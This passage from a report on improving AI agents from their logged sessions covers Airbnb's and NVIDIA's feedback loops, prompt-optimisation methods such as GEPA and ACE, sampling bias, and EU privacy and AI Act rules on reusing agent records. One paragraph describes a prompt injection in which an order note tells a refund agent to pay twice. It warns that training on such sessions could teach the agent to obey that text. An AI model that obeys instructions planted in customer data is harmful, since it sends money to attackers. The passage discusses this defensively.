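Cleaning may explain much of the rest. Airbnb had a model check the live labels for conflicts with what the staff wrote, and for replies that ignored their instructions. This filter removed 14.3% of the examples for retrieval and ranking and 34.5% of those for writing. Without it, training on the live labels gave 67.0% and 39.4% on the two retrieval measures and 0.112 on the citation measure, the same as the older labels. Zhao and colleagues don't report whether the older labels went through the same filter, so the benefit of labelling during live work remains unclear. The test cases also came from the live process, which favours models trained on it. The paper doesn't compare customer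 satisfaction or the time to resolve a case.

The choice of training examples affected the results. When Airbnb trained only on pairs where staff clearly preferred one reply, helpfulness rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but the citation score fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When it also required that staff had used the reply, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score was 0.137. The second requirement may matter because staff can like a draft without trusting it enough to send it.

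The training helped small models most. Helpfulness rose from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. A company that already pays for a strong model will probably gain more from better retrieval than from training the model that writes the answers.

Staff can add some of the labels after the customer has a reply. In the timing experiment, which covered about 2,000 cases, labels for missing information agreed with reviewers' checks 76.5% of the time when staff added them during the conversation, and 63.9% when they added them later. Timing made little difference for the other three labels.

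### NVIDIA's small router

NVIDIA's internal assistant, NVInfo, is available to more than 30,000 employees. A model called the router sends each question to one of seven specialised parts, such as the ones for holidays and company policies. Another step rephrases the question as search terms. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) used employees' ratings to find faults in these two steps and trained smaller models to replace the originals.

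In three months, they collected 1,224 ratings, of which 495 were negative. The assistant received about 2,000 questions a week, so users rated fewer than one in 20. They attributed 26 of the negative ratings to the router, which, for example, sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday calendar. They attributed an estimated 16 to rephrasing, as when the system expanded the abbreviation RESS to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services". Fixing both steps completely would therefore have prevented only about 8.5% of the negative ratings.

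The team used a model judge to find misrouted questions. It flagged 140, but only 32 had actually been misrouted, a precision of 23%. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which is hard to reconcile with these counts, since 77% is the share of flags that were false.

They added the 32 corrections to 729 other questions, removed duplicates, and used 60% of the remaining 685 examples for training and 40% for testing.

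| Router | Accuracy | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, the original | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B with prompt-tuning | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B after training | 94% | Not reported |

The smaller model costs less to run, but employees would hardly notice its speed, because a complete answer took about 12 seconds.

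The equal accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems. The number of other examples, 729, is the same as the number of positive ratings, so their labels are probably the original router's own choices. If so, the original router is right on those 729 by definition and wrong on the 32 corrections, and it scores about 96% whatever its true accuracy. A small model that copied all of its mistakes would get the same score. Shukla and colleagues don't report accuracy on misrouted questions alone, which would be the useful comparison.

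NVIDIA found ten rephrasing mistakes among 250 negative ratings and chose four as examples. A much larger model used these and internal documents to write 5,000 more. On 500 of those, the trained 8B model scored 77.5% and a 70B model without this training scored 73.8%, a difference of about 18 answers. The test questions were synthetic, like the training data. NVIDIA doesn't report whether negative ratings became less common afterwards, or whether a list of company abbreviations would have worked as well.

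### Which repair to try first

Training is rarely the cheapest repair or the easiest to undo.

| Change | What it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the failure into a permanent test | One trace and the correct outcome | Delete the test |
| Repair a tool or document | An engineer or an editor | Restore the earlier version |
| Revise the instructions | Dozens of tasks and a way to score them | Restore the old text |
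| Train a small component | Hundreds of checked examples and access to the weights | Switch back to the old component |
| Train the main model | Far more sessions and computing power | Restore the old weights and retest every task |

A company can use tests to check whether a repair worked and whether a later change has undone it. NVIDIA keeps about 300 questions with correct answers and expected sources for this purpose.

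The shop can turn the double refund into a test by replaying the session with a dummy payment service that responds after 31 seconds and checking that refunds for the order never exceed $150. The agent issues a second refund after only 2.5% of timeouts, so a single run would usually pass even if the fault were still present. The shop would need 119 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

The payment tool is easier to test and is also the right place for the repair. When the shop approves a refund claim, its software should create the missing idempotency key and attach it to every payment request for that claim. In the example, the second request arrives half a second after the first payment goes through, so the service returns the original confirmation instead of paying again. The agent then correctly tells the customer that $150 is on its way.

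The model mustn't choose the key, because it might generate a new one for the retry. The key also can't be the order number alone, or the service would refuse a legitimate refund for a second broken lamp in the same order. The shop can test the tool without a model or any training by sending the same request twice, in a single run, and checking that only one payment goes out.

### Automatic revision of instructions

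Some faults do come from the instructions, and a model can help to revise them. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that repeats three steps until it has used a fixed number of runs:

1. It runs the agent with one version of the instructions on a few training tasks.
2. A model reads the traces, the scores and any written feedback, such as error messages, and proposes new instructions.
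3. The agent repeats the same tasks with the new version. If the score improves, GEPA keeps the version and scores it on a separate validation set.

GEPA picks the version to revise at random from those that score best on at least one validation task, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. A version of the shop's instructions that handles late returns unusually well could therefore be chosen for further revision, even if another version has a better average score.

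GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B, a small open model, on six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9, using about 3,900 runs per benchmark. Reinforcement learning reached 48.9 with 24,000 runs, but did better than GEPA on competition mathematics. GEPA also works with models whose weights a company can't access, and raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2.

Some of these gains reflect very basic starting instructions, in one case a single sentence. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) points out that the gains reported for several methods of this kind are particularly large when the starting prompt is weak. A company that has refined its instructions for months should expect smaller gains.

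Repeated rewriting can also destroy useful detail. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) observed a system cut its accumulated notes from 18,282 tokens to 122 in one step. Its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had achieved without notes. Their method, ACE, keeps a playbook of separate lessons. A model extracts lessons from each trace, another turns them into short entries, and ordinary code adds the entries to the playbook and merges duplicates.

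On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4 to 59.4, while GEPA reached 46.4. ACE used 357 runs, compared with GEPA's 1,434. But ACE depends on reliable feedback. In a financial labelling task where it had no correct answers to learn from and updated the playbook as it went, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

### Playbooks that lower success

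Later experiments with ACE were less favourable. In *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11 combinations of model, benchmark and feedback, using three open models, all much smaller than the one in the original study's main tests. The first playbook helped in five combinations, made little difference in two and made results worse in four. In one combination, three playbooks written from the same tasks in different orders gave success rates of 82.5%, 58.9% and 30.0%, compared with 78.4% without a playbook.

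One harmful rule required the agent to always give an answer when it finished, although many tasks didn't call for one. With this and similar rules, one model gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of such tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model that assessed the lessons tagged the rule as helpful 123 times and never as harmful. That model received only sessions in which the agent had the rule, so it couldn't compare them with sessions without it.

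Pham and colleagues make that comparison with a randomised experiment. They divide the lessons into eight groups and include each group in a practice run with a probability of one half. If $y$ is the success score and $z_j$ is 1 when group $j$ is included and 0 when it isn't, the group's effect is

$$\theta_j = \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid z_j = 0].$$

The groups that appear are chosen at random, so the effects of the other groups average out. The method keeps the groups that help, then tests the shortened playbooks against the complete ones and against no playbook. Across ACE and a similar system, average success was 66.9% with this method, 55.5% with complete playbooks and 54.1% with no playbook. However, writing three playbooks and keeping whichever did best in practice, or none, gave 66.4%, so most companies could start with this simpler approach.

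Revised instructions can also fit the practice tasks too closely. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) used GEPA on an agent that works in a computer terminal. Its success rate on the 12 practice tasks rose from 62.5% to 70.8%. On ten new tasks, the revised agent succeeded in seven of 20 attempts, compared with ten of 20 for the original. That difference is small, and the researchers work for a company whose rival method did best in the study. The revised instructions are better evidence of too close a fit, because they had grown from 5 lines to 103 and contained notes on individual practice tasks.

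### Cases that nobody labels

Companies often label only the sessions that customers escalate to staff, because a person reads those anyway. Suppose the shop's customers escalate 600 of 10,000 sessions, and staff judge that 540 of them needed a person. If the shop trains a small model on these labels to decide when to transfer a customer, the model will learn that 90% of customers need a person.

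The shop can correct this by also labelling 200 random sessions from the other 9,400. If two of them needed a person, each stands for 47 sessions, and the overall share is

$$\frac{540 + 2 \times 47}{10{,}000} \approx 6.3\%.$$

In general, each labelled session is weighted by $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the probability that the company would label it. The estimate here is rough because it depends on two sessions, but it is far closer to the true figure than 90%. Zhao and colleagues plan a similar correction if Airbnb makes labelling optional for its staff.

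Weighting the labelled sessions can't correct for sessions that had no chance of being labelled. Customers who receive two refunds don't escalate, so labels from escalated sessions alone would include no double refunds. NVIDIA's reliance on voluntary ratings has the same weakness, because an employee who believes a wrong answer has no reason to rate it down.

### Preparing the examples and releasing the change

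The shop should remove sessions under security investigation from the working copy before it trains a model or revises instructions, and leave the originals untouched for the investigators. If an order note contained an instruction to pay twice, training on that session could teach the agent to obey such notes. A model that revises instructions automatically from the traces could also turn the attacker's text into a permanent instruction, so a person should read every proposed change. Once the investigation ends, a confirmed attack makes a good test case.

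Test tasks and near-copies of them have to stay out of the training data. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) groups questions by their source article and assigns each group to one of three sets, with 24 tasks for training, 24 for validation and 500 for testing. The shop could group its sessions by customer, so that a complaint and its follow-up stay in the same set.

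Training data also needs ordinary sessions alongside the failures. A model trained only on refunds that went wrong may learn to hold every refund. Airbnb trained its writing model on equal parts old and new examples. In a comparison of training strategies, mixing old and new examples raised document-ranking precision by 8% on older cases and 4% on recent ones, compared with training on new examples alone.

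Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing a change to a small group first and having a procedure for reverting it. If the shop gives a new version to 5% of its users, it will see about 500 sessions a month. A fault that affects one session in 20 would appear about 25 times. But only about 40 of the 500 sessions would include a refund timeout. If the new version still paid twice after 2.5% of those timeouts, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no double refunds that month. The test of the payment tool would catch that fault before the release.

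## Laws and contracts on keeping and reusing agent records

The law may allow the refund shop to keep the record of its double refund but not to train a model on it. If the customer lives in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the messages, the order number and the payment, because they concern a person the shop can identify. The GDPR requires every use of such data to have a purpose. Training a model is a different purpose from investigating a possible fraud, so the shop has to justify each separately.

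### When a company may reuse a record

Under the principle of purpose limitation, a company has to specify why it collects personal data. It may later use the data only in ways compatible with that purpose, unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the two purposes are linked, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect the person, and what safeguards exist. Reading refund sessions to check that refunds go through is closely linked to what the shop's customer asked for. Training a fraud filter on those sessions is less closely linked, and using them to train a customer service model that the shop would sell to other shops is much less so.

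The company also needs a legal basis for each use. The most detailed guidance for AI is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The opinion concentrates on legitimate interest, a basis that doesn't require consent, and leaves compatibility aside. The company must have a lawful, precise and real interest, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people the data is about must not outweigh it. The EDPB accepts that developing a conversational agent, detecting fraud and improving threat detection can be legitimate interests.

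The shop would struggle most to show necessity. The EDPB considers personal data unnecessary if the company could achieve its purpose in a less intrusive way. An idempotency key would stop the double refund without any training, so the shop could hardly argue that it needs thousands of customers' messages to fix the problem. It would have a better case for training a model to recognise false damage claims, because no simple repair can do that.

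The customer's reasonable expectations then matter a lot. Mentioning training in the privacy policy isn't enough to create those expectations. The EDPB also considers whether the data would change the service only for that customer or for everyone. It cites a 2023 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could outweigh users' rights, because the data use was so extensive and users couldn't expect it.

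A company can improve its legal position by masking names and addresses, offering an unconditional opt-out, and waiting between collecting the data and using it so that people have time to object. Cursor's training cycle of about five hours would leave its users very little time to do so, while a company that retrains once a month can wait long enough for people to respond.

Health details and other sensitive data need a further exception. According to the Court of Justice, if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them at that time, a single sensitive item puts the whole set under the prohibition. A customer might mention that the lamp fell during an epileptic seizure. If one session in 200 includes a detail like this, the shop receives about 50 a month, so it should look for them before copying anything into a training set.

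### Drafts that could change the answer

In July 2026 the EDPB published two relevant drafts. Under one of them, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. If the shop replaced names with codes and gave the sessions to a university that had no realistic way to identify anyone, the GDPR might not apply to the university's use.

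The shop's software vendor would not have the same freedom. Under the GDPR, a vendor that handles data on the shop's instructions is a processor, and Mondaq's *Privacy Corner* (2026) reads the draft as binding processors to their customer's view of who is identifiable. Many software contracts let the vendor use "anonymised" customer data to improve its own products. On this reading, the vendor can't rely on such a clause while the shop can still identify the people in the data. The consultation on the draft ran until October 30, and the final text may differ.

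The other draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), covers only data that companies take from websites. But its suggestions for using less personal data, such as filters and synthetic examples, would work equally well for agent sessions. The EDPB has also promised joint guidelines with the European Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

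On October 21, 2026, EU governments agreed on a negotiating text to amend the GDPR that would explicitly recognise legitimate interest as a basis for developing and operating AI. The privacy organisation noyb calls this "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports that noyb believes the text would create a presumption in companies' favour and remove many user IDs from the GDPR's scope.

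By contrast, the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that the text keeps the current definition of personal data and adds a provision on when a person is identifiable. Both accounts could be right, because the new provision might narrow what the unchanged definition covers. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026) makes a more measured objection to an earlier version from October, which would keep the three-part test but settle in advance part of what each company now has to prove.

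Companies can't rely on any of this yet, because the European Parliament still has to adopt its own position. IlSoftware.it's *GDPR, l'UE apre all'AI senza consenso* (2026) says that current duties remain unchanged.

### Erasing a session that has shaped a model

A customer can ask the shop to erase her data, for example once the shop no longer needs it. The shop may refuse if another law requires it to keep the record or it needs the record for a legal claim. Otherwise it has to find every copy, including those in the labelling tool, the test set and the training set. A customer code in each record makes the copies fairly easy to find.

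It is harder to tell whether the model's weights contain personal data, because training spreads the influence of one session over many numbers. The EDPB holds that a trained model can contain personal data. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting training data about any person from the weights, or of obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. A router that only chooses among seven destinations has a fair chance of meeting this standard, but a model that writes replies might reproduce an address that appeared repeatedly in its training data.

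| Method of erasure | What it achieves | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the session and its copies | Later training can't use it | Everything the model has already learnt from it |
| Filter the model's outputs | Users see the data less often | The data in the weights, which a rephrased question may bring out |
| Train the model to forget the data | The model reproduces it less readily | Traces that are hard to rule out |
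| Retrain from a version that never used the session | The session no longer influences the weights | Copies of the old model elsewhere |

The shop can test for memorisation by adding invented order notes to the training data, each with a random six-digit code, and later prompting the model to complete them. A model that hadn't memorised a code would produce it by chance about once in a million attempts. Passing such a test gives limited reassurance because, as the EDPB points out, it shows resistance only to the attack tested.

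Retraining without deleted sessions is realistic for small components. Companies normally have one month to respond to an erasure request, and NVIDIA trained its router on only about 411 examples, so a company could repeat such training every month. Live training is much harder to undo. To remove a session after a month on Cursor's schedule, a company would have to return to the version before that session and train again. The later sessions would no longer fit, because they record users' responses to versions that the new training would never produce.

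A playbook of written lessons is easier to correct, because an employee can search it and delete an entry. The shop would need to record which sessions each lesson came from, since a reworded lesson may not contain the customer's name.

If a company unlawfully trained a model on data, an authority can order it to erase the affected part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the authority can order it to erase the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and the authority may consider that the company could retrain the model instead. A company that knows which sessions went into which model version can propose a narrower remedy than erasing the whole dataset or model.

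### Duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that provide or use high-risk AI systems to keep logs. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The provider, which develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose. This period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 19*. Article 26, as quoted by the software vendor Flux Point Studios, applies the same minimum to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

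Stand-alone high-risk systems include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure (National Law Review, 2026). An agent that screens job applicants is therefore high-risk, but an ordinary refund agent probably isn't. The employment category also covers AI that evaluates workers' performance, so the shop could accidentally create a high-risk system if it also used its refund agent's model judge to rate support staff.

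An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has postponed these duties. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and delays most obligations for high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Stand-alone systems now have until December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, has until August 2, 2028, a year later than before. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL lists automatic logging among the postponed duties.

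The minimum retention period doesn't permit a company to train on the logs. It also doesn't require the full text of every conversation, because Article 12 concerns events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. A company can keep a record of the agent's tool call, what happened and who approved it, and delete the customer's words earlier if the record remains understandable without them.

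Other laws set their own retention periods. If the shop were a German company, it would have to keep the accounting vouchers for both $150 payments for eight years. That duty doesn't cover the chat about the broken lamp, so different parts of one session need different deletion dates.

### When the records concern employees

Coding agents and support tools also create records about the people who use them. In Germany, employees can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act gives the council a right of co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so the employer needs its agreement before introducing one. The Federal Labour Court applies the rule to any system capable of monitoring employees, whatever the employer intends.

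A store of coding-agent traces almost certainly qualifies if it records each developer's prompts, approvals and interruptions. Airbnb's labelling process would raise the same issue in Germany, because it produces a timed record of each support worker's decisions. If the employer and the works council can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can also ask a court to stop a system that the employer introduced without the council's agreement.

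In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT in a browser through their own accounts. The employer had no access to the data in those accounts, so it couldn't use it to monitor staff. A court would probably rule differently on an agent that the employer runs and whose traces it keeps.

A works agreement for coding agents could let engineers use traces for debugging and security investigations but forbid managers to use them in performance reviews. It could also allow productivity figures only for groups of at least ten people. But the Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that a works agreement can't lower the GDPR's protection. Once the AI Act's postponed duties apply, employers will also have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

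### What model providers allow

A company's contract with its model provider may prohibit training on the company's records even if the law allows it. The table compares three providers' terms as of particular dates. Providers revise their terms often, and the OpenAI version in the table is three years old, so a company should check the version in its own contract.

| Provider and date | Training by the provider on business data | Training by the customer on outputs |
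|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business terms of November 14, 2023 | "We will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services." | Not for AI models "that compete with our products and services", with two exceptions |
| Anthropic, commercial terms of June 17, 2025 | "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." | The customer may not use the services "to train competing AI models" |
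| GitHub Copilot, data policy in effect from April 24, 2026 | No training on data from Business and Enterprise plans | The policy doesn't cover this |

GitHub's policy allows it to train on data from individual plans (Free, Pro and Pro+) unless the user opts out. An employee who works on company code with a personal Copilot account may therefore be giving GitHub training data that the company's own plan would have protected.

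The restrictions on outputs affect the shop because a provider's model wrote some of the text in its trajectories. OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers the rights to their outputs but still limit what customers may train with them.

OpenAI's exceptions allow customers to use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and to build models that classify or organise data, provided the customer doesn't distribute those models. The shop's filter for risky refunds would fit the second exception. If the filter used only order amounts, timeouts and ledger results, it wouldn't contain any model output and so wouldn't need the exception.

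It is less clear whether the shop could train an open model on its recorded sessions to replace the provider's model. The new model would handle only the shop's refunds, so it would hardly compete in the market, but the provider would lose the shop's business. The shop should ask for written permission before paying for training.

### A plan for the refund trace

The shop can settle most of these questions by deciding in advance which fields each purpose needs. The periods below are suggestions, and a lawyer may shorten them.

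| Field | Quality | Security | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A customer code, to detect repeat contacts | The same code, plus a key that reveals the name in a suspected fraud | A code that keeps one customer's sessions in the same data set |
| Message text | The sessions that the judge or a reviewer reads | Flagged sessions, including order notes | Selected sessions with personal details masked |
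| Tool arguments | Amount and order code | Amount, order, payee and credential | Amount, with an invented order and payee |
| Outcome | Refund total and any repeat contact | Refund total and whether the shop recovered the money | A label that a person has checked |
| Rating | Yes, beside a random survey | Rarely | Only together with the outcome |
| Who has access | Quality reviewers | Fraud investigators, with a log of each access | Engineers, to the masked copy only |
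| How long | Text for 90 days, scores for two years | 12 months, or until a case closes | Until the next retraining, and 12 months at most |

Keeping text for only 30 days may be too short, since OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare intrusion. With a 90-day limit, investigators would still have had the text. But a shop that discovered a prompt injection after five months would have the payments and tool arguments but not the order note, unless it had flagged the session earlier. Keeping all text for a year would avoid that loss, though a data leak would then expose far more customers.

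The shop also needs to enforce the separation in its software, because the masked copy protects nobody if engineers can query the security store. With separate stores, however, an investigator needs more time to join the records.

### What redaction and aggregate analysis lose

Redaction removes or replaces personal details before people or models use a record. Software does this imperfectly. If it finds 98% of personal details and a session contains five, the chance that at least one remains is

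$$1 - 0.98^5 \approx 0.096.$$

Out of 10,000 redacted sessions, about 960 would still contain a personal detail, if the errors are independent.

Removing every name may not make a session anonymous. GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping* explains that the EDPB's draft guidelines consider whether someone can isolate a record, link it to others or infer something about a person. Very few sessions contain two $150 refunds 31 seconds apart, so anyone with access to the payment ledger could quickly find the customer. The redacted session is therefore still personal data for the shop. Rounding the amounts and removing the times would make the customer harder to identify, but an engineer could then no longer study the timeout.

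Aggregate analysis avoids showing people individual sessions. Anthropic described an early example, Clio, in December 2024. A model extracts attributes such as the topic from each conversation, and software groups conversations with similar meanings. A model instructed to omit private details then writes a title and summary for each group. Clio discards groups that are too small, and another model checks the summaries for private information. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

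Clio can also reveal abuse that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam. But Clio could easily miss the shop's 20 double refunds. If the minimum group size were 50 customers, it would either drop those sessions or merge them into a large group about damaged goods. As in Anthropic's study of interruptions, reviewers also can't easily check the model's labels. A model still has to read every conversation to summarise it, so the GDPR applies to the analysis even if the result is anonymous.

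A small minimum group size offers limited protection against a determined attacker, who could open 49 accounts and write conversations resembling those of one target. Urania, a system that Google researchers described in 2025, offers a mathematical guarantee instead. It adds random noise when it groups conversations and selects keywords, and a model writes each summary from the keywords without seeing the conversations. The guarantee, called differential privacy, has this basic form:

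$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

Here $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of records that differ only in one person's data, $M$ is the analysis, and $S$ is any set of possible results. With $\varepsilon = 1$, adding or removing one person's data can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. A smaller $\varepsilon$ protects people better but requires more noise.

Suppose the shop publishes the number of customers who received a double refund, counting each customer once. The standard method for $\varepsilon = 1$ adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which hardly matters for a monthly count of 20. But the privacy loss adds up across reports. If the shop publishes a count every week and wants a total $\varepsilon$ of 1 for the year, each count needs 52 times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 74, while the true weekly count is around five.

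The shop is therefore better off limiting who can see its internal weekly count and adding noise to the few figures it shares with outsiders.
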